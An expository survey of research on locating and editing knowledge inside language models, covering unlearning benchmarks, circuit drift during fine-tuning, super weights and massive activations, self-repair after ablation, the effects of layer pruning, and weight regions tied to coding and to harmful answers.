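Choosing the right depth for learning, or the right neurons, doesn't guarantee that a change stays contained. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes benchmarks by Chang and colleagues for methods of finding the neurons behind a memorised passage. The methods can find neurons that contribute to the passage, but removing them often damages the model's memory of other passages too.

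### LACUNA

Testing whether unlearning methods change the right weights in practice requires knowing which weights are right. Taking the answer from a localisation method would be circular, because a high score would show only that two methods agree, and both could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the weights before the model saw the data.

They divided the personal records of 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, leaving out the token vectors, the weights of the rescaling steps and the last two layers. They then continued training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of these records and ordinary text. Training on a record could change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. A smaller share would have been a more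 precise target, but the models couldn't memorise the records well enough with 1 or 2 per cent of the weights.

The unlearning methods had to remove the records of three groups and keep those of the other three. The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how strongly unlearning had changed it, or by how far unlearning had reversed the change that stored the records. A method's final score is the probability that a random weight from the target set scores higher than a random weight from outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and one that ignores location would get 0.5. There are several reasonable ways to score a weight, and they used whichever gave each method the highest final score.

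They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, with its projection that protects other facts, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to pick the parts to change, both try to locate the knowledge first. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model and may change any weight. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was told the true location. It used plain gradient ascent with a retain term, restricted to the target weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were as follows:

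| Method | Precision score | Unwanted addresses still reproduced (% of tokens) | Other records still reproduced (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 |

None of the existing methods did noticeably better than chance at changing the right weights, and the scores were almost the same in the larger model and for the other kinds of record. AlphaEdit couldn't separate the records it should remove from those it should keep. Boglioni and colleagues attributed this to the shared question format, which made the activations for the two sets overlap heavily, the same problem as with overlapping keys.

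OracleGrad's 0.915 is to be expected, since the method was allowed to change only the target weights. The figure is presumably below 1 because some of those weights hardly moved. The more important result is that OracleGrad made the model forget the addresses almost completely and did little harm elsewhere, with a much simpler objective than SimNPO's. In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of record, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

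Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the records would come back by training the models a little further on other people's records and questioning the models repeatedly. Many of the email addresses returned after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, although its precision was barely above chance. High precision therefore isn't always necessary for lasting removal, though SimNPO's harm to general knowledge suggests that it may have achieved this partly by damaging the models indiscriminately.

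It isn't clear how much of OracleGrad's success comes from knowing the location. It also used a different objective from SimNPO and changed far fewer weights than SimNPO could, since the three target groups together made up only 15 per cent of those available. Boglioni and colleagues don't report running OracleGrad on an equally large set of random weights. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no benefit from changing the right weights, but they didn't test whether the knowledge would return. Neither study shows that changing the right weights makes forgetting last longer than changing equally many wrong ones.

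Planted records may also be easier to remove than ordinary knowledge. LACUNA keeps the records to forget and the records to retain in separate weights, which is close to ideal for removing them. Ordinary training doesn't keep facts separate, and they end up sharing weights. The restriction also made memorising harder, as the models learned more of the records when training could change every weight. A model trained without the restriction might therefore spread a record more widely. The target is also much coarser than the location of a single fact, because it covers some 600 people's records together. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

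### Maps that go out of date

A map of a model's important components describes the model before the change, and training can make the map wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning on tasks such as arithmetic and classifying a sentence's sentiment. At each stage, they identified the task's circuit, a small set of connected components that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. Each component is a single weight matrix, such as the one that produces an attention head's queries.

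The circuits moved a great deal during training, even on tasks the model could already do. Attention components moved much more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues link this difference to the view that attention handles skills, such as continuing a pattern, while MLPs hold factual knowledge.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the original map was useful. While training Mistral on arithmetic, they also tried to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They compared training the whole model, training only the 800 components in the arithmetic circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. Training the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random components. They think this is because the map leaves out components that would have become important later, which training can't use if they are frozen.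 Supporting this, a larger circuit did beat an equally large random set.

The success of the random components suggests that training fewer weights can help by itself, wherever those weights are, so the comparison missing from LACUNA would be useful.

If facts sit mainly in MLPs, and MLPs change more slowly, maps should last longer when the aim is to remove factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared unlearning on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, with unlearning the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The numbers are the share of unwanted questions that the model got wrong and the share of science questions it still got right, both in per cent:

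| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Biology: retained | Pattern skill: forgotten | Pattern skill: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

The circuit's lead over random components was about 2 points on both measures for biology, and less than 1 point for the pattern skill. Chen and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, and they argue that localisation has looked useful largely because people have tested it on factual knowledge. But even for biology the lead is small, and training the whole model preserved slightly more of the science knowledge than either restricted version.

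A map of the fine-tuned model works better than a map of the original. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, identified the circuit in the result, then went back to the original weights and trained only that circuit. This produced clear gains on both arithmetic and the science questions, but it requires a full training run just to find the circuit. A practical version would have to predict where the circuit will move, and the researchers suggest that gradients, which indicate how training is about to change the weights, may be the best place to start.

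## Parts that every ability depends on, and parts the network can replace

Some individual weights matter far more than others, although random sets of weights did about as well as carefully chosen ones in several of these experiments. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a single weight in Mistral 7B to zero sends its perplexity to infinity and lowers its score on a set of easy science questions from 80 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. By contrast, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five clearest induction heads in GPT-2 Large, which continue repeated patterns, left the model with more than 96 per cent of that ability.

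### A few enormous numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B as it read short sentences. Each layer's output contained about 40,000 numbers, with a median size of 0.2. Up to four were enormous, the largest around 2,500. These always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues call a number a massive activation if it is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

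Three other terms are easy to confuse with this one:

| Term | What it is | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One number in the stream, at one token | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median |
| Outlier feature | A whole dimension of the stream | Above 6 at more than 6% of tokens, in more than a quarter of the layers |
| Super weight | One entry in a weight matrix, usually $W_2$ | Zeroing it multiplies perplexity many times over |
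| Critical neurons | A small set of activations | Masking the whole set raises perplexity at least tenfold |

In the term "outlier feature", "feature" means a dimension, whether or not it represents anything. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier features, and none of them is one of the two dimensions with massive activations.

A network can depend on a part that holds no knowledge or skill. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero only at layer 2, where they first appear. Perplexity went to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing equally many ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts was also harmless, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. The later layers evidently depend on these activations, but their values are nearly the same for every text and so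 carry almost no information about what the model is reading.

### How one weight reaches every later layer

Massive activations come from one or two early MLPs. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two readings of the input $x$:

$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

Here $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's input weights, and $w_j$ is its column of $W_2$. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth version of ReLU and is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. If both readings are large, doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation.

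In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B to the MLP in the second layer. In one example, entry 894 of the MLP's input was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. To test whether this entry was the trigger, they gave the MLP random inputs and moved the largest value to entry 894. Massive activations appeared, but not when the largest value was moved to either of two other entries. When entry 894 is large, nearly all of the output comes from neuron 1417, so the MLP in effect adds a greatly magnified copy of that neuron's column to the stream. A few entries in the column are far larger than the rest, and these become the massive activations, which reach sizes of about 400.

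A super weight is probably one of these large entries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found unusually large entries of $W_2$ behind the massive activations in Llama 2 7B, and noted that this fits the paper by Yu and colleagues that introduced super weights. (The two accounts disagree on a detail. The one by Sun and colleagues treats SiLU as if it returned its input unchanged, which Mao and colleagues found to be roughly true in only one of six models.)

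The stream then carries the large values forward. What later layers add in those dimensions is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values stay almost constant until one or a few MLPs or attention layers near the end cancel them. In between, every layer rescales the stream before using it:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and the two largest values at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. After rescaling they are about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. So every layer in the middle of the network receives nearly the same vector at that position, whatever the first word was.

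Attention heads use this constant. A head's attention proportions have to add up to one even when no token has useful information, and many heads in the middle layers put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Setting the super weight to zero removes the vector these heads rely on at the first token. Their attention then shifts to other tokens, at every later position and in dozens of layers, which would explain why the damage isn't limited to one ability.

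Transformers don't have to rely on massive activations or attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one by changing the architecture or training, without making the model worse at predicting text. The 2024 study found that models trained with an explicit constant in their attention layers don't develop massive activations.

The training objective also affects how much a model depends on a single dimension. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaDA-8B, a model of almost the same design that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They removed the dimension with the largest activations from each model. On a small set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 83 to 79 per cent and LLaDA's from 83 per cent to zero. LLaDA answered one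 question about the price of glasses with "buy buy buy". LLaDA's dominant dimension has large activations at every token, so it resembles an outlier feature more than a massive activation.

### Three neurons in a 72-billion-weight model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero one at a time until perplexity rose tenfold. Their "neurons" include the outputs of $W_2$ as well as the hidden neurons inside an MLP, and most of the critical ones were outputs of $W_2$.

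All 21 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, had such a set, of between 3 and 45 neurons. Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,400, and its scores on seven benchmarks, including code, mathematics and factual questions, fell to zero. Guessing would have earned some points on the multiple-choice tests, so the model had presumably stopped giving readable answers. The perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude mentioned in the paper's summary happened in Gemma 7B. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest set, and masking its 45 neurons raised perplexity only from 7 to 101.

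The neurons in a critical set can compensate for each other, so a researcher who tests them one at a time can wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The critical set in Llama 3.2 1B has four neurons. Perplexity is normally 17.9. It was at most 18.5 with any one of the four masked and at most 24.9 with any three masked, but 1.6 million with all four masked.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons aren't just unusually large values, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding error, but the collapse would also be the same at all three levels if the neurons were massive activations. Most of the critical neurons are in the same place as the massive activations, at the output of $W_2$, often in early layers, so the two could well be the same.

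### What identifies a critical weight

A weight's size is not a reliable guide to whether a network depends on it. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, between one and six in each, and all five collapsed. In OLMo 1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models (three Llamas, a Qwen and a Gemma), they zeroed the two largest weights in $W_2$. Perplexity changed by less than 0.1 per cent in four of them and fell by under 0.2 per cent in Gemma.

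They conclude that super weights aren't universal. But the two groups of models differed in how the weights were chosen as well as in their design, and other results suggest that the second group has critical parts too. Qin and colleagues found a critical set of 11 neurons in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Mao and colleagues traced massive activations to a single column in another, Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment therefore shows that the largest weights can be unimportant, but not whether these models have super weights elsewhere.

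A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance because its contribution also depends on how strongly its neuron fires. A weight of 1.2 adds only 0.12 to the stream if its neuron fires at 0.1, whereas a weight of 0.8 adds 400 if its neuron fires at 500. For this reason, Yu and colleagues looked for spikes in activations. Spikes are easy to find, since the largest ones in OLMo 1B occurred at the same nine positions in all 1,000 texts. But they only identify candidates, since zeroing just two weights was enough to ruin that model. Qin and colleagues found that ranking neurons by activation size or by gradient also failed to identify the critical sets, even with up to 1,000 neurons masked.

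The only way to prove that a weight is critical is to remove it and test the model. Critical parts can compensate for each other's removal, so the test has to remove candidates together as well as individually. The result applies only to the model tested.

Critical weights also seem to be bad places to edit. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of OLMo 1B's largest weights on science questions, and its accuracy fell from 61 to 26 per cent. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64 per cent. Few of the 4,096 largest weights can be super weights in the strict sense, and the random comparison is a single run. Still, the result is a good reason to leave such weights out of an edit.

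### Self-repair

Other parts look important, but removing them does little harm because later parts make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it by comparing a part's direct contribution to the answer with what the model loses when that part is removed.

The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens are called logits. Since the final stream is a sum, each part's share of a logit is easy to compute. If part $i$ adds $c_i$ to the stream, its direct effect on token $y$ is

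$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{w_y\cdot c_i}{s}$$

where $w_y$ holds the output weights for $y$ and $s$ is the factor that rescales the final stream. Ablating the part usually removes its direct effect, and if nothing else changed, the logit would fall by the same amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_i$$

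In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed facts from CounterFact, replacing each layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them did a lot of harm because later layers work from their output.

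Rushing and Nanda studied single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. Self-repair was common among heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. A model could compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all for losing the same head on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

They estimate that the final rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

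$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $s'$ is the factor after the ablation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $s'$ is smaller than $s$ and the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $s/s'$ is 1.02. The change is $0.02\times15 - 1.02\times0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in scale has repaired more than half the damage, although no other part has changed what it does.

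Larger models may repair less of the damage from an ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They ablated the heads that fetch the right name and compared the models at an equal loss of direct effect, 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million weights made up for the whole loss and slightly more. In the model with 12 billion, the output still lost 0.38 logits.

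Part of the reason is that some later heads push down whichever name is in the lead. When the lead shrinks, they push less, which offsets part of the loss. This push equalled 25 per cent of the normal gap between the two names in the smallest model and 5 per cent in the largest, so easing it could offset far more of the loss in the smallest. The largest model still had working backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from responding to a somewhat larger ablation, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

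This trend comes from tests of one kind of sentence on fairly small models. It is hard to compare with the 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues found, because they ablated whole layers and tested factual recall. Still, it suggests that a deletion that looks safe in a small model may not be safe in a large one.

### Reaction or release

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that appear to compensate for an ablated part already oppose it in the intact model, and that removing it also removes the opposition. On this view, the network does not detect damage and respond to it, as the word "repair" suggests.

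They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 sets it halfway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict, and fitted

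$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A part with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, for example, it contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at −1. These values lie on one straight line, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see a switch from opposing the answer to supporting it.

Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, which is hard to explain if backups stay off until something breaks. The main evidence is narrow because it comes from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues considered only parts whose output weights favour or suppress words to do with truth. In a check on GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about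 Mary and John, seven of ten heads showed the same pattern.

The best-known example of a backup fits either account, because two measurements can't distinguish a linear increase from a switch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, one head's direct effect on such sentences rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main name-fetching heads are removed.

On either account, a harmless ablation doesn't show that a part was unused, because something else may have taken over its work when it was removed. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, for example, ablating the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 4 and 64 per cent of the induction ability, depending on the model. In Pythia 2.8B, ablating the whole community of 443 connected heads that includes those five destroyed 97 per cent, while ablating an equally large set of other heads destroyed only 3 per cent. The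 ability depended on that community, but a test of five heads could easily have missed this.

A better test is to ablate a part together with its likely backups, or to hold later parts at the values they had in the intact model. This matters for removing a dangerous skill, because deleting the parts that normally produce it may leave the backups in place. It also matters for repeated pruning, because if the first deletion was harmless only because a backup took over, deleting the backup next could do much more damage.

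### What general pruning damages first

A common way to shrink a model is to remove the layers that least change the direction of the residual stream. This would do little harm to any ability if small changes were unimportant.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used this method on four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed 2 of 16 layers from Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2 and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5. They then retrained the pruned models on answers that the original models had given, using 1 million or 4.5 million tokens. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models, as a percentage of each model's score before pruning:

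| Ability | After pruning | After 1 million tokens | After 4.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (using software tools) | 0–5 | 54–97 | 62–98 |
| Mathematics | 0–7 | 15–38 | 29–58 |
| Structured output (data in a set format) | 4–49 | 73–149 | 75–133 |
| Following instructions | 20–66 | 58–71 | 59–77 |
| Refusing unsafe requests but not harmless ones | 75–85 | 96–104 | 97–102 |
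| General knowledge | 57–87 | 67–115 | 67–115 |

Function calling and mathematics kept at most 7 per cent of their scores in every model. Even a lighter cut of four layers reduced both to about zero in Qwen2.5. Removing a single layer from Llama 3.2 did less damage, but mathematics still fell to 35 per cent of its score, while every other ability kept at least 75 per cent.

Knowledge and refusal held up less well than the table suggests, because a model can score on those tests by guessing. After Dhoka and colleagues corrected for this, refusal kept 29 to 64 per cent of its original score. Knowledge kept 0 to 68 per cent, though two of the original models were only a little better than chance. The combined refusal score also hides a safety problem, since the original models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe requests and the pruned ones only 29 to 51 per cent.

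The worst losses may partly reflect how the tests work. A function call has to be right in every detail, and a solution to a mathematics problem needs several correct steps in a row. If a model gets each token right 95 per cent of the time, it will produce a correct 50-token answer in only 8 per cent of cases, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one correct token. A small loss of reliability throughout the network could therefore look like the complete loss of an ability. Many of the function calls failed because software could not read them. Only 6 per cent of pruned Llama's calls were readable, and none of Qwen's were.

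The recovery of function calling fits this explanation. Training on a million tokens, which took fewer than 400 steps, brought it back to between 88 and 97 per cent in three of the models. Qwen, which had lost a quarter of its layers, reached only 54 per cent. Mathematics recovered much more slowly. Longer training improved it in every model but left it well short of full recovery, and in SmolLM2 the extra training lowered function calling from 93 to 77 per cent.

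It isn't clear how much of the models' restored performance was recovered and how much was relearned. The retraining data closely resembled the tests, and the mathematics problems came from the training half of the collection used for testing. Dhoka and colleagues accept that this may overstate the recovery. Mathematics performance returned slowly despite this similarity, so the models had probably lost more than the ability to set out an answer properly.

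## Weights tied to one capability

Removing one skill from a model while keeping the rest requires finding weights that the skill depends on and other abilities mostly don't. Super weights are unsuitable because zeroing one damages everything the model does. Several groups have looked for skill-specific weights by scoring every weight twice, once on examples of the skill and once on ordinary text.

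### Scoring and subtracting

Let $L$ be the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on examples of the target skill. Setting a weight $w_i$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$L(w_i=0) - L \approx -I_i, \qquad I_i = w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Multiplying the slope of the loss, given by the gradient, by the distance a weight must move to reach zero estimates how much removing that weight changes the loss. Zeroing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 should raise the loss by about 0.01, while zeroing a weight of 5 with a gradient of −0.0001 should add only about 0.0005. One forward and backward pass scores every weight, whereas ablating them one by one would take billions of runs. The approximation holds for small changes to single weights, but deleting millions at once is a large change, so researchers still have to test the result by ablation.

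The next step subtracts the weights that also matter for other things. If $\mathrm{top}_k$ stands for the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of all weights, the capability region is

$$R = \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\text{target}}) \setminus \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\text{general}})$$

Suppose any score above 5 counts as high. Weight A scores 9 on code and 8 on general text, B scores 7 and 1, and C scores 6 and 1. All three are candidates because they score high on code, but the subtraction removes A because it also scores high on general text. B and C form the region. Without the subtraction, deleting the region would also delete A and damage the model's general language ability.

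But writing code still depends on A, so the region is only part of what the skill depends on. C may be vital for mathematics, but the procedure cannot detect this if the general text contains little mathematics.

What counts as "specific" depends on the comparison data. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for task-specific neurons in models specialised for mathematics or code. They used activations instead of gradients, and compared each neuron's average activation on the target task with that on dialogue and questions about short passages. Removing about 10 per cent of the neurons, starting with the most task-specific, destroyed performance on the target task. They left code out of the comparison for the mathematics models, and mathematics out for the code models, because the two skills seem to share structure. Their method can therefore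 label a neuron "specific to mathematics" even if coding needs it just as much.

### Matched controls and double dissociation

Deleting millions of weights could harm a model no matter which weights they are. A matched control tests for this by deleting the same number of other weights from the same matrices, with a similar spread of sizes. If the control does little harm, the number and size of the weights can't explain the damage from the original deletion.

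Deleting randomly chosen weights is a weak control because most weights matter very little individually. If deleting the selected weights harms the capability more, that shows the search found important weights, but they could be important for almost anything. A stricter control deletes the weights ranked just below the selected ones.

Even a large loss of one skill and a small loss of another may be misleading, because the same damage can lower scores on some tests more than on others. Programs, like the function calls in the study by Dhoka and colleagues, have to be exactly right, so slight damage throughout the network could look like a selective loss of coding ability.

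Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries and look for a double dissociation. In a network, this means that ablating one set of weights removes skill X and spares skill Y, while ablating another set removes Y and spares X. Fragility can't easily explain both results, since each skill survives damage that destroys the other. X and Y may still rely on many of the same weights, because both ablated sets exclude the weights most important to both skills.

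### A region for coding

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, reported that changing a small set of weights strongly affects coding but largely preserves other functions. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, used the same kind of importance score to find coding regions in three models. They scored the weights on programs in ten languages and removed those that also scored highly on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. The programs included no Python, because the main test, HumanEval, consists of 164 Python problems.

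They tried values of $k$ from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the table shows the results at 0.5 per cent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. All scores except perplexity are percentages.

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
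| | Region | 0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| | Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.3 |
| | Region | 0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| | Matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| | Region | 0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.5 |
| | Matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |

All three models lost the ability to solve any of the Python problems, while the controls lowered their scores by at most 6 points. Since the search never used Python, the region must contain something that different programming languages share. The region is also smaller than 0.5 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction removed about a third of the candidates and left roughly 24 million weights.

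The damage to mathematics varied widely between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on the region cut the GSM8K score by more than three quarters, while the control hardly reduced it, so mathematics in that model clearly depends on many of the same weights as code. At $k = 0.1$ per cent, code and mathematics each lost roughly half their score. In the other two models, mathematics lost less, and the control accounts for much of that loss. Kum and colleagues call the regions "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

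Perplexity nearly doubled in Llama 3.1 8B, so ordinary prediction suffered too. HumanEval is also a fragile test because it requires long, exact answers. The study doesn't show a double dissociation, which would require a second region whose removal destroys mathematics and spares coding. The controls do rule out the possibility that deleting any weights of the same number and size would cause the same damage. But they don't show how much of the drop to zero comes from losing something specific to programming and how much comes from a general loss of precision.

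### The same region after compression

People usually compress or fine-tune a model before using it, so a region is more useful if it also works in the altered model. Kum and colleagues compressed each of the three models in six ways. Three of the methods rounded the weights to 4 bits, and the other three pruned 30 per cent of them. The researchers then zeroed each original model's region in its compressed versions.

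In a seventh comparison, two copies of each model were trained on the same 500 general instructions, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA, and the region was then moved from the fully trained copy to the LoRA copy. This shows that a region can carry over between two similar training runs, which is slightly different from showing that it survives LoRA training.

In nearly all of the 21 pairs, zeroing the original region reduced the HumanEval score to zero or close to it. The effect was weakest for Mistral with LoRA, which kept less than a tenth of its score. Zeroing the matched controls left the models with between 61 and 115 per cent of their scores. Pruning had zeroed no more than 3.4 per cent of any region, so it can't have already carried out most of the ablation.

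But when Kum and colleagues repeated the search on the altered models, they recovered only 22 to 73 per cent of the original region, with a median of about 60. When they repeated it on an unchanged model with a different sample of texts, they recovered at least 92.7 per cent on average, so the choice of texts explains little of the difference.

Both results can be true because the search ranks weights and keeps only those above a cut-off. Compression changes the weights and gradients slightly, which may be enough to push many weights across the cut-off. A weight that drops off the list may matter almost as much as before. The old list then still contains enough of the weights essential for coding, even though a new search would choose a rather different set.

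Kum and colleagues tested which weights mattered by separately zeroing those on both lists, those only on the old list and those only on the new one. Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.8 per cent on HumanEval after quantisation with GPTQ. Zeroing the 4.2 million shared weights reduced the score to 0.6 per cent. Zeroing the 6.1 million only on the old list reduced it to 18.9 per cent, and zeroing the 5.8 million only on the new list reduced it to 33.5 per cent. So zeroing weights that the new search had passed over removed more than half the score.

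Zeroing the shared weights alone did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, including six of the seven in which they were the smallest group. But it brought the score to exactly zero in only four pairs, which suggests that the other weights usually contribute something. These tests had no matched controls, so some of the damage from zeroing the larger groups may not be specific to coding.

The exception was Llama 3.1 8B after magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. It had the lowest overlap, 22 per cent. Zeroing the shared weights lowered its HumanEval score from 53.0 to 22.6 per cent, zeroing the old-only weights lowered it to 13.4, and zeroing the new-only weights lowered it to 6.1. Zeroing no single group brought the score to zero, although zeroing the whole original region nearly did. Coding in this model therefore seems to depend on weights in all three groups. Pruning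 had halved the model's mathematics score before any ablation, so this model may have changed more than the other compressed models.

Chen and colleagues found that an old map of a model's circuits was a poor guide to which parts to train. The coding result is compatible with this, because breaking a skill by ablation only requires a list that includes enough of the weights the skill needs, while improving the skill requires a list that includes the weights most useful to change.

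Each result comes from a single run on a fairly small model, with each compression method tested at one strength. Kum and colleagues compressed the models before ablating them, so their results don't show whether an edit made before compression would survive it.

### Weights behind harmful responses

Models that have learned to refuse dangerous requests can usually still answer them if someone gets round the refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to remove the ability to answer as well. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. For each model, they collected harmful answers from a version that no longer refused, and scored the weights on these answers. They then excluded the weights that mattered most for harmless instructions.

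Orgad and colleagues kept the sign of the score for the harmful answers. A negative $I_i$ means that zeroing the weight makes the harmful answer less likely, and they deleted only weights with negative scores. The coding study used absolute values, so its regions can also include weights that hinder coding. For the harmless instructions, Orgad and colleagues also used absolute values, to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction.

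The final set made up between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of all weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001 per cent is about 80,000. In Llama, the candidates made up 0.004 per cent of weights before the subtraction, so most of the highest-scoring weights must have mattered for harmless instructions too.

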